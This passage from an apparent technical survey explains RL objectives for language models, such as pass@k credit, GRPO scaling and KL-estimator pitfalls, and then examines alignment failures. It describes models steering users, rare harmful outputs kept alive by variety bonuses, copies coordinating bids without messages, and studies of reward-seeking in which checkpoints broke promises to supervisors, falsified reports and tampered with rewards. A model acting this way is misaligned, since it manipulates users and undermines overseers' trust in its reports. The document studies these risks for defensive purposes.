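The subtracted score doesn't depend on yᵢ, so subtracting it doesn't change the gradient on average. In the example, the best answer now gets 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 and the others get 0.

How much leave-one-out credit reduces variance depends on how often the model's answers are right. Suppose a model with a single adjustable logit gives 8 answers, and the set scores 1 if any of them is right. If each answer is right half the time, nearly every set would succeed without any given answer, so the update is almost pure noise unless the other answers' score is subtracted. Leave-one-out credit subtracts it and reduces the variance by a factor of about 256. If each answer is right only 5% of the time, the variance falls by just 11%, because the other answers seldom succeed and there is little to subtract.

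Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, warn that subtracting the other samples' average set score from that of yᵢ biases the gradient, because the other samples' scores also depend on yᵢ. In the extreme case, where the set is the whole group, all samples have the same score and the difference is always zero.

### Rewarding any success in k tries

When a program can check answers, a developer may care only whether at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a prompt with probability p, this happens with probability

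1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

which researchers call pass@k. Suppose 2 of 16 answers are right and k is 4. Inserting the observed rate of 1/8 into the formula gives 0.41, which is too low on average because the formula is concave in p. The unbiased estimate, in use since 2021, is the chance that 4 of the 16 answers, picked at random, include a right one:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) = 1 − 1001/1820 = 0.45

Here c is the number of correct answers and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Walder and Karkhanis prove that no unbiased estimate exists with fewer than k samples. This fits the rule about polynomials, since pass@k has degree k.

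The training estimator averages the leave-one-out credit over every subset of size k drawn from n answers, of which c are right. A wrong answer gets zero credit, and a right answer gets the share of subsets in which it is the only right one, C(n − c, k − 1) / C(n, k). With 16 answers and k = 4, each right answer gets 0.20 if 2 are right, 0.03 if 8 are, and zero if 14 or more are. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) reaches the same cutoff by differentiating pass@k directly, and also derives a version for GRPO.

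This credit is never negative, so the average advantage is above zero. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes an estimator whose advantage averages to zero, to make training more stable.

In Walder and Karkhanis's experiments, training for pass@8 increased the share of maths problems a model solved within 16 attempts but slightly reduced the share it solved in one. An entropy bonus helped less with 16 attempts and hurt single attempts about as much. The table shows both shares.

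| Training | Gemma 2 9B: one / 16 attempts | Llama 3.1 8B: one / 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| for one attempt | 22.2% / 42.6% | 51.2% / 56.8% |
| for success in 8 attempts | 20.7% / 48.4% | 48.6% / 61.9% |
| for one attempt, with entropy bonus | 20.9% / 44.0% | 48.5% / 58.2% |

They also report that changing k gradually during training can improve both measures, and that a larger k restarts learning on hard problems where ordinary training stalls.

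The same method also works for rewards that aren't simply right or wrong, and with these it encourages risk. In a toy example, a program samples a number from a distribution whose mean it can adjust. The reward is the square of the number if it is between 0 and 1, and zero if it is above 1. The best mean gets closer to 1 as k grows, because a few samples above 1 don't matter if another lands just below it.

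### What dividing by the standard deviation does

Ordinary GRPO has a nonlinear objective too. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, work out what it maximises when right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. The rewards for a prompt then have standard deviation √(p(1 − p)). Subtracting the mean leaves the average gradient at ∇p, as before, and dividing by the standard deviation turns it into

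∇p / √( p(1 − p) ) = ∇[ 2 arcsin(√p) ]

GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin(√p) over prompts, where p is the model's probability of answering a prompt correctly. A policy gradient that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards maximises the average of p. Rejection sampling, which draws answers until it finds correct ones and trains on those, maximises the average of log p.

Each function's slope is the weight placed on improving a prompt's success rate. The formula for GRPO assumes unlimited samples. Davis and Recht also give a formula for finite groups, which produces the column for 16 samples.

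| Success rate p | Average success | GRPO, unlimited samples | GRPO, 16 samples | Success in 8 tries | Rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 3.7 | 7.5 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.06 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | 2.8 | under 0.001 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 1 | 10 | 3.7 | under 0.001 | 1.0 |

GRPO gives extra weight to both very hard and very easy prompts, whereas pass@8 gives almost no weight to a prompt that the model already solves half the time. With groups of 16, GRPO's extra weight at the extremes is much smaller than the arcsine formula predicts, because most groups contain no right answer when the model solves the prompt only 1% of the time.

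For a single prompt, these choices all have the same optimum, a success rate of 100%. They differ when an update helps one prompt and hurts another. Suppose an update would raise the success rate on a hard prompt from 5% to 10% and lower it on an easy one from 90% to 80%. Average success would fall from 47.5% to 45%, and GRPO's objective would also fall. But the average chance of at least one success in 8 tries would rise from 67% to 78%, and the objective for rejection sampling would also rise. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses this effect to explain why single-attempt success can drop under pass@k training. The extra weight on hard prompts can make the combined gradient oppose the gradient for single-attempt success.

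Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to plain p. A model flexible enough to solve every prompt would reach the same success rates under all of them, though the choice could still affect the course of training.

With a KL penalty, the scaling matters even for one prompt. GRPO's weight is about 2 or more at every success rate, so the reward counts at least about twice as much relative to the penalty if the program doesn't scale the penalty too. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, GRPO's success rate then converges to a fixed value higher than the reference model's.

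Dividing by the standard deviation does clear harm when outcomes are random. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and half of a group's answers forecast 70% while the other half forecast 90%. With squared error as the penalty, the 70% forecast loses 0.21 on average and the 90% forecast loses 0.25, because the 90% forecast does slightly better when the event happens and much worse when it doesn't. After the division, whichever forecast was closer to the outcome gets +1 and the other gets −1, however large the gap between their errors. The 90% forecast is closer 70% of the time, so training favours it. For the same reason, training then favours 99% over 90%. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained with GRPO became extremely overconfident about random outcomes, while models trained without the division stayed well calibrated.

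### A KL penalty with no effect

Training software computes gradients automatically, so a programmer might estimate the KL penalty by averaging the log-ratio, log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ), over the samples and let the software differentiate the result. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show why this fails. The gradient of the penalty has two parts:

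∇KL = E[ ∇log π(y) ] + E[ log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) ∇log π(y) ]

Automatic differentiation treats the samples as given and returns only the first part. The expected value of this part is E[ ∇log π(y) ] = Σ ∇π(y), which is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. The penalty therefore adds noise to the gradient and, on average, does not move the learner towards the reference model. The same happens to an entropy bonus if the software differentiates the sampled values of −log π(y).

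The remedy is to treat the log-ratio as a reward and hold it fixed during the update, which gives the second part. For the KL penalty this is the full gradient, whereas in Newcomb's problem the gradient with the reward held fixed pointed the wrong way.

Many programs use a less noisy estimate of the penalty, which adds π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1 to the log-ratio. The added term averages zero, so the estimate stays unbiased. But differentiating it, as GRPO does, gives the gradient of the reversed divergence KL(π_ref‖π) instead of the gradient of the penalty. Half the squared log-ratio is a biased estimate of the penalty, but differentiating it gives exactly the right gradient.

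Suppose a model suggests pasta 90% of the time and curry 10%, while the reference model suggests each half the time. The table shows the average gradient of each penalty with respect to pasta's logit. Training moves against this gradient, so a positive number makes pasta less common, as it should. The last column shows what Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues observed when they trained 7B and 8B models on maths (*A Comedy of Estimators*, 2025).

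| Estimate | How the program uses it | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| log-ratio | as a reward | 0.20 (correct) | stable |
| log-ratio | differentiated | 0 | often unstable |
| less noisy estimate | differentiated | 0.40 | stable |
| less noisy estimate | as a reward | −0.20 | collapse |

The last row has the wrong sign. The less noisy estimate is 2.39 for the rare curry and only 0.14 for pasta, so using it as a penalty makes curry even rarer. This probably explains much of the collapse.

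Shah and colleagues found that the correct version worked better than the reversed one, though both were stable. With a coefficient of 0.05, it improved Qwen2.5-7B's scores by an average of 6% on maths tests and 19% on science tests, relative to the reversed version. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gains were 16% and 4%.

The reversed penalty also has a different optimum, βπ_ref(y)/(λ − r(y)), where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the original dinner example, both penalties give about 57% curry at β = 0.2. At β = 0.05, the intended penalty gives 96% curry and soup about once in 68,000 times, while the reversed one gives 85% curry and 1% soup. The mistake can therefore help preserve variety, as long as the model still occasionally samples the rare answers. Tang and Munos nevertheless call it a bug, because the effect comes from a term that programmers added only to reduce noise.

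Penalising each token (a word or piece of a word) separately adds another error in long answers, because it ignores how an early token changes the log-ratios of later ones. A correct update credits each token with its own log-ratio and all later ones. When Tang and Munos trained an 8B model to imitate a 70B one, the reversed penalty did little to reduce the intended divergence. The correct gradient for separate tokens reduced it, and the gradient for whole answers reduced it faster. When they trained an 8B model on maths and it stayed close to its starting point, the reversed and correct penalties performed about equally well.

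### When the environment reacts

In all these cases the program can compute how its own probabilities enter the score. It generally can't do this for a bank's borrowers or a video site's viewers. Basu and colleagues derive the full gradient for an environment whose rewards r_π and transition probabilities P_π depend on the policy. With A(s, a) for the advantage of an action and V(s′) for the value of the next state, it is

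∇V(π, π) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( A(s, a) ∇log π(a|s) + γ V(s′) ∇log P_π(s′|s, a) + ∇r_π(s, a) ) ]

summed over the steps t of an episode. The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The other two count how a change in the policy moves people between states and changes their rewards.

(Basu and colleagues' printed theorem weights the transition term by A(s, a), which can't be right. That advantage is the same for every next state, so the term would average to zero, just like the differentiated log-ratio. Their algorithm uses the return observed after each step, which does depend on the next state.)

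Suppose a share p of a site's recommendations are long videos, viewers return the next day with probability 0.9 − 0.2p, and a returning viewer is worth 10. Raising p by one percentage point reduces the expected value per viewer by 0.02 through the transition term. At p = 0.5, the developer can see from the site's records that 80% of viewers return, but not that this rate falls by 0.2 percentage points for each point added to p. To use the formula, the developer needs a model of how every reward and transition probability responds to the policy's parameters. The developer could fit such a model to data from several past policies, but any error in it would bias the gradient.

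Using the full gradient could improve returns substantially. Basu and colleagues divide a policy's shortfall from the optimum into what the optimal policy would gain in the current environment and what it would gain by changing that environment. Methods that seek stability reduce only the first part. In a grid simulation with 1,000 rounds of training, the full-gradient method reached an average return of about 18, or 11 with an entropy bonus. Mandal and colleagues' repeated retraining stayed near 0, and a variant that reuses data from earlier deployments did not do notably better. By the end, the retrained policy had almost stopped changing, while the full-gradient policy was still changing. The simulation covers only one small environment, and it compares the methods on a measure that only the full-gradient method tries to maximise.

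### Estimating the gradient by deploying policies

A developer who doesn't know how the environment reacts can still measure the result. A two-point zeroth-order estimate deploys two slightly different policies and compares their scores:

d × u × [ J(θ + δu) − J(θ − δu) ] / (2δ)

Here u is a random direction of length 1, d is the number of dimensions and δ is the size of the change. Averaged over directions, this estimate approximates the full gradient. Chen and Huang use only directions that keep the probabilities in each state adding up to one. They also keep every probability above a minimum because, with an entropy bonus, the gradient grows without limit as a probability approaches zero.

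In Newcomb's problem, a program that one-boxes 60% of the time earns 8 on average, and one that one-boxes 40% of the time earns 7. The estimated slope is (8 − 7)/(0.6 − 0.4) = 5, which is the full gradient, and the developer can calculate it without knowing anything about the predictor. Sampling actions under either policy would have given an estimate of −5.

This method requires deploying each policy and collecting many samples from it. Individual payoffs in Newcomb's problem range from 0 to 15, so estimating the slope to within about 1 takes 1,500 games with each policy. Reducing δ from 0.1 to 0.01 would reduce the estimate's bias when the objective is curved, but reaching the same precision would take about 100 times as many games.

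Each direction also needs its own pair of deployments. Chen and Huang's simulation, with 5 states and 4 actions, has 15 independent directions, so measuring the full gradient once takes 30 deployments. Measuring along a single random direction takes only two deployments but gives a much noisier estimate. For a network with billions of parameters, a developer could realistically vary only a few settings, such as the weight of a bonus.

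Each policy has to stay in use until people have adapted to it, and the two policies can't share an environment. In Bell and colleagues' example of self-driving cars, a trial that mixed careful and aggressive driving in one city would give only the frozen-reward gradient. To measure the full gradient, the company would need to run the policies in separate cities or separate periods, each for long enough that other drivers change their habits.

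## What new failures do these objectives open for aligned models?

A company that tests driving policies in separate cities can measure how other drivers adapt to each policy. Training on those measurements favours policies that change the drivers in useful ways. Training a news recommender in the same way to predict clicks favours recommenders that change what people like to read. Developers call a model aligned when it does what they and its users intend, and they often check this by judging outputs one at a time. Such checks can miss a model's effects on its readers and behaviour that appears only once in a thousand answers.

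### Changing people to predict them better

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, separate two ways to lower a model's performative risk. If φ is the model now in use and θ is its replacement,

PR(θ) = DPR(φ, θ) + [ DPR(θ, θ) − DPR(φ, θ) ]

The first term is the new model's loss on the data that the old model produces, and lowering it is learning. The bracket is the change in loss caused by the new model's effect on the data, and lowering it is steering. In the earlier coin example, replacing the stable model (θ = 0.25) with the optimal one (θ = 0.33) raises the first term from 0.1875 to 0.1944, but the bracket is −0.0111, so the total loss falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833. Frozen updates respond only to the first term, while the full gradient also rewards steering.

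Some predictions are meant to steer people. A collision warning works if the driver brakes and avoids the crash. Steering is a problem when the developer wanted a better model, but accuracy rises because the audience has become easier to predict. Suppose a site's model predicts the clicks of half its readers with 90% accuracy and those of the other half with 60%, for an average of 75%. If the second group leaves, accuracy rises to 90% although the model has learned nothing.

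The possible gain from steering depends on what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call performative power, which measures how much a platform can change people's behavior through its predictions. If no change of model could alter the clicks of more than 3% of users, steering can lower the average squared error by at most 0.03, because changing one yes-or-no outcome changes its squared error by at most 1. A small site therefore has little to gain, while a dominant platform may have a lot. Even a small gain in score could still involve widespread harm, since 3% of a billion users is 30 million people.

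### How selection brings a hidden incentive back

Frozen updates don't reward steering, but Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that this safeguard can fail when developers add a second layer of selection. They call an incentive hidden if some behaviour would raise the score but the learning algorithm doesn't respond to it.

In the main test, a program plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. A program that always defects averages −½ per round. Cooperating lowers the current reward by ½ but raises the next one by 1, so a program that always cooperates averages 0. The algorithm counts only the current reward, and its designers want it to ignore the future, so the intended behaviour is to defect. Cooperation stands for any sacrifice that makes later data easier to score well on.

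Under ordinary training, the learners almost always learned to defect. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many learners train in parallel. At regular intervals, the program replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, even though the reward was the same.

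The inner layer compares actions within one learner's experience, where defecting always scores ½ more than cooperating after the same previous move. The outer layer compares whole learners, and the cooperative ones score higher because they benefit from their own earlier cooperation. This is much like deploying two policies and comparing their scores, so it recovers the full gradient that the inner algorithm leaves out.

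Cooperation appeared even when selection took place after every step, so a longer time horizon is not the only cause. This is probably because a learner that cooperates now had usually cooperated a step earlier too. In a separate test with Q-learning and no outer loop, the learner kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. It mostly repeated its last move, so its estimates gave extra weight to the rewards for cooperating after cooperating (0) and defecting after defecting (−½), which favored cooperation.

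The same pattern appeared in a prediction task where the program predicted two random numbers, each with an average of zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one number removed the randomness of the other in the next round. This adds at least 0.25 to the current expected squared error but can reduce later error by more. The program often learned this strategy under population-based training but not under ordinary training.

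Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates still gives up ½ in reward, but the benefit now goes to whichever learner arrives next, so selection no longer favours cooperation. Context swapping returned behaviour in both tests to near normal, although up to 20% cooperation remained when populations were small and selection was very frequent.

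It didn't work in their simulated news recommender, where showing users a topic increased their interest in it, and users came back more often if they liked the top article. Population-based training made predictions more accurate, but it also shifted users' interests further and changed the user base faster. Among equally accurate learners, population-based training caused extra drift only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that weak learners couldn't exploit the incentive.

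The designers built the drift into the simulated users, so the experiment shows that selection can increase drift but doesn't measure how much drift a real site causes. A company runs a similar outer loop when it compares chatbot versions for months and keeps the one that users return to most. This could plausibly make a language model steer its users, but that is a conjecture because these experiments didn't involve language models.

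Keeping the incentive hidden doesn't preserve people's tastes either. Krueger and colleagues distinguish having no incentive to change preferences from having an incentive to protect them. They think the first is often better, since people should be free to change their minds after a good argument. Frozen updates can still change people by accident. Hardt's recommender, for example, can end up favouring the videos that respond most to promotion.

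### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast can be accurate and still do harm. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospital models that estimate a patient's chance of dying. If the estimate is high, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient may die as a result, which makes the forecast look correct in the records. A model that predicts which patients will return to hospital can have the opposite problem, because a good follow-up visit prevents the return and makes the warning look wrong.

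An honest public forecast, one that is still accurate after it is published, usually exists. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount a 1954 result to this effect, by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and also by Herbert Simon. Let R(p) be the true probability of an event after someone publishes the forecast p. R(0) can't be below 0 and R(1) can't be above 1, so if R is continuous, there must be some p for which R(p) = p, and that forecast is accurate when published.

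When a forecast affects the outcome, several different forecasts may each be correct if published, and rewarding accuracy can favour a harmful one. Suppose a bank fails with probability 10% if the public forecast is 10%, but a forecast of 95% starts a run on the bank and makes it fail with probability 95%. Both forecasts are honest. The expected squared error is 0.09 for the first and 0.0475 for the second, so a forecaster that minimises expected squared error will choose the forecast that causes the run. Retraining with frozen updates doesn't favour the forecast with the lower error, but it can settle on either one, depending on where it starts.

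The best-scoring forecast may not even be honest. A proper scoring rule is one that rewards honesty when forecasts have no influence. For a yes-or-no event, let G(p) be the expected score of an accurate forecast p. If the forecast influences the event, the expected score is

G(p) + G′(p) ( R(p) − p )

Setting the slope to zero gives the error at a best forecast strictly between 0 and 1:

p − R(p) = R′(p) G′(p) / G″(p)

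For squared error, G′/G″ is p − ½. In the coin example, R′ is 0.2, so the optimal forecast of 83% is about 7 percentage points too high.

Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues proved in 2023 that for yes-or-no events with limited influence, some scoring rules make the highest-scoring forecast as close to honest as one likes. For example, if G(p) = exp(Kp), then G′/G″ in the formula is 1/K, and setting K = 10 reduces the coin's error to 2 percentage points. This rule also gives accurate forecasts a higher score when p is higher, so if the developer defined p as the probability that the bank survives, the forecaster would prefer survival.

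With K = 10, that solution penalizes a small error near 90% about 3,000 times as heavily as the same error near 10%, so training would barely correct errors in low forecasts. The developer also has to know which outcome is better. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no scoring rule can give the same guarantee when there are more than two possible outcomes.

Another approach is to score only forecasts that nobody acts on. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed this in 2017 for question-answering systems. For example, the operator might seal a randomly chosen 1% of answers, wait for the events, and score those answers against the outcomes. Readers receive the other 99%, which are not scored. The system can't raise its score by influencing readers, because only the answers they don't see are scored.

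The main practical objection is that these forecasts describe what would happen if nobody saw them. They are useful for warning of a crash that people can then prevent, but a central bank can't use them to predict what will happen after it publishes a forecast. The method also uses only 100 of every 10,000 forecasts for training. Sealing may fail if copies of the same model publish related forecasts, since a copy's published forecast can influence the event on which a sealed one is scored. A model that had no influence during training may also behave differently once it detects that it has some.

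A third proposal has two forecasters compete, with each earning its own score minus the other's. If a forecast makes the event easier to predict, both scores rise and the difference stays the same, so a forecaster gains nothing by steering the event. Competition can also counter lies about options that nobody tries. Suppose a manager asks about two projects, one with a 60% chance of success and one with 5%. A single forecaster could call the first hopeless so that the manager chooses the second, which is easier to predict. Nobody would discover the lie, because the first project would never be tried. But a competing forecaster can gain by correcting it.

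The proof for this scheme assumes that both forecasters have the same information. If one has none and always predicts 50%, subtracting its constant score removes none of the incentive to steer. Identical copies would have the same information, but a copy that expects the other to reason the same way has no incentive to be honest, because they will tie and score zero whatever it predicts. Both proofs and experiments support this kind of competition, but no one knows how any of the three proposals would affect language models that advise real people.

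### Harm that pays for variety

A variety bonus can pay for outputs that the developer would never want. With an entropy bonus of weight λ, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(reward/λ). Suppose a prompt has one safe answer and one harmful answer whose reward is 5 lower. At λ = 1, the harmful answer's share is

e⁻⁵ / (1 + e⁻⁵) = 0.67%

or about 6,700 times per million requests. A penalty of 5 looks large next to a bonus of weight 1, but the entropy bonus for an answer is −log π(y), which grows without limit as the answer becomes rare. No finite penalty can therefore remove an answer completely. To reduce the share to one in a million, the gap would have to be 13.8 times λ.

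The number of harmful answers also matters. If there are 100 different harmful answers for every safe one, each with the same gap of 5, they make up 40% of the output. A KL penalty is safer if the reference model is already safe. If that model gives the harmful answer once in a thousand, training with a penalty of weight 1 and a gap of 5 reduces this to about 7 in a million.

Developers could instead reward variety only among acceptable answers. The table compares four bonuses of weight 1 for a prompt with one safe and one harmful answer.

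| Bonus | Best policy's harmful share, gap of 5 | Best policy's harmful share, gap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| entropy of all answers | 0.67% | 38% |
| 1 whenever two samples differ | 0 | 38% |
| −log π(y), only for safe answers | 0 | 39% |
| entropy among the safe answers alone | 0 | 0 |

When the gap is small, the third bonus can lead the policy to give harmful answers, even though it doesn't reward them. The bonus for a safe answer grows as safe answers become rarer, so a policy with only one safe answer can get the bonus only by giving that answer less often. The full gradient leads to 39% harmful answers. Frozen updates lead to none, because the safe answer receives more reward than the harmful one at every step. The fourth bonus avoids this failure by measuring variety after excluding harmful answers.

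Rewarding variety depends on a classifier that can tell which answers are acceptable. Suppose a prompt has nine good answers and one harmful one that the classifier scores just as highly. With an entropy bonus, the best policy gives the harmful answer 10% of the time. Without the bonus, all ten answers would tie, and nothing would push training towards the harmful one. Rewarding variety therefore makes training more likely to reach the classifier's mistakes, and makes people who study the outputs more likely to notice them.

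Experiments on diversity rewards in language models focused on quality and variety, so the argument for this failure rests on arithmetic. The arithmetic also limits the risk, because only the ratio of the reward gap between safe and harmful answers to λ matters. At λ = 0.1, a gap of 5 makes the harmful answer so rare that no deployment would produce it. The risk is real where the reward barely distinguishes harmful answers from safe ones.

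Selection among copies can preserve rare harmful behavior even without a bonus. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models a "lineage", such as all the deployed copies of one model. The copies follow the same policy but may act differently. In one example, an assistant can send or withhold a document. All copies face the same conditions at the same time, and those that take the unrewarded action leave no successors.

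Suppose the document is confidential and people reward sending it on a share p of occasions. If a share f of the copies send it, the lineage shrinks or grows in proportion to f on those occasions and to 1 − f on the others. Its long-run growth rate, apart from a constant, is

p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

which is highest at f = p. If people reward sending on one occasion in a hundred, the fastest-growing lineage sends the document 1% of the time. A lineage that never sends it does better on most occasions and then dies out.

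This conclusion depends on harsh selection. If unrewarded copies leave more than about 1% as many successors as rewarded ones (the exact threshold is p/(1 − p)), the fastest-growing lineage never sends the document. Companies rarely discard every copy of a model after one bad week, so this theoretical model is more useful as a warning about extreme selection than as a description of current practice.

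### Faults that no single output shows

A developer who looks for rare harm by sampling needs many samples. If a model misbehaves once in a thousand answers, the chance of seeing no case in n independent answers is 0.999ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 2,995, so about 3,000 samples give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A behaviour that occurs once in a million answers takes about 3 million samples. If the reviewer recognises only half of the cases, both numbers double. Even if 3,000 samples show no harm, there could still be hundreds of cases in the first million real requests, and the sample gives no evidence about situations that the test prompts don't cover.

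Other faults don't appear in any single answer, so a reviewer who reads answers one by one will miss them, however many they read. Suppose two products are equally good and a chatbot recommends the sponsor's product 60% of the time. Each recommendation is defensible, but counting the recommendations in about 200 answers would usually reveal the bias.

Coordination among copies is harder to notice. Suppose two purchasing agents bid in a series of auctions, and each bids high half the time, so that its record looks like a series of coin tosses. If in every auction exactly one of them bids high, they never compete. Independent agents would produce that pattern across five auctions only about 3% of the time. A reviewer can therefore become suspicious quickly, but only by comparing the two records.

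Copies of one model could do this without exchanging messages, for instance by taking turns according to the auction number. There is only weak evidence that current models would do this unprompted. The small model in Arabi and colleagues' coin test could not keep to a stated probability, so it would have been bad at following a secret quota. In other experiments, identical agents failed to divide shared resources even when that was their task. Stronger models may be better at both.

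To check pooled outputs, a developer has to guess what to count. Testing 1,000 statistics at the usual 5% level will raise about 50 false alarms in a model with no faults. If the developer finds a real bias, scoring answers separately may not remove it, because each answer was acceptable on its own. The developer would need a distribution-dependent objective, with a reward based on the shares of different answers, like the one Kulkarni and colleagues used to balance languages.

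### Would a model look for these openings?

All the failures so far can arise without any model intending them, but a model that cares about its score might also look for them deliberately. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever process scores or monitors the model.

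To measure this, they trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and in the other the preferences are reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often two checkpoints from the training of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise.

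| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards task completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| early in training | 40% | 24% |
| late in training | 87% | 9% |

Højmark and colleagues saw the same growth in a second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports. Across 14 coding tests, the model also became more likely during training to side with the grader over users or developers, though not equally in all of them. These checkpoints came from a run without safety training, so the results don't describe the model OpenAI released.

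The result may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, a language model with public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The amount or variety of training could explain the difference, but we can't tell which from one failed replication.

A formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, helps to explain how such a tendency could spread. Let z be 1 for answers with some trait and 0 for the others. Under the replicator equation, the trait's share q changes at the rate

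dq/dt = Cov(r, z) = q(1 − q) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

If 20% of answers reason about the grader and earn 0.7 on average, while the rest earn 0.6, the rate is 0.016. The reasoning doesn't have to cause the higher reward, because any trait that tends to accompany success also spreads. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the full equation on features inside a language model over 20 GRPO updates. The equation has a second term for changes in the trait within the same answer, which the experiment removed by training only the later layers. The equation tracked the features accurately, and features that had no initial correlation with reward stayed close to their starting levels overall.

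The equation also holds for policy-dependent rewards if it uses the current rewards. It shows why selection within a batch may not favor steering. If a trait raises the reward of every answer equally, answers with the trait get no more reward than answers without it, so the covariance between the trait and reward is zero. Selection favors the trait only when it compares whole models, as Krueger and colleagues' outer loop did.

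Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) develops a framework of this kind, called Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. If training is split equally among 100 environments, a trick that works in one environment is reinforced in only 1% of the training, while working out what the grader wants may help in all 100.

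*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety in the environments makes reward-seeking dominate even when it is very rare at the start. The variety required follows roughly a power law in the initial rarity. But arithmetic and careful checking also help in many environments, so the argument explains why general strategies spread but doesn't show that the winning one will be reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motives that training could favour, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise. It suggests that developers can help well-meant motives score almost as highly, for example by using inoculation prompting, where they tell the model during training that exploiting the reward is allowed. Højmark and colleagues caution that models trained this way can still generalise badly.

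There are more arguments than experiments on whether reward-seekers would exploit distribution-dependent objectives in particular. The closest experiment on language models is in *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, which trained models in four environments with built-in loopholes. One loophole involved tampering with the reward, and another involved the model evaluating itself. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. However, a model can exploit an objective without being a reward-seeker. The model that learned to answer 0 to every question under majority voting could have learned to do so through reinforcement alone.

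A reward-seeker could find such a solution sooner, because it could work out that the easiest way to match its other samples is to give an answer that would occur to it in every sample. It could also steer outcomes under frozen updates. If it compares several forecasts and publishes the one it expects to score best, it will predict the bank run, and the training data will show that the forecast was accurate.

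In other cases, a reward-seeker's behavior depends on how it thinks about its copies. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that knows its policy, a reward-seeker that treats the prediction as fixed takes both boxes. One that treats its choice as evidence of what the predictor expected takes one box, and so behaves as if it followed the full gradient. A developer who relies on frozen updates to prevent steering is therefore making assumptions about how the model reasons as well as about the training algorithm.

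Højmark and colleagues' method could test this directly. A developer could teach one copy of a model that its grader rewards agreement with the majority and another copy that its grader rewards correct answers, then check whether the first copy starts to give answers that are easy to agree on.
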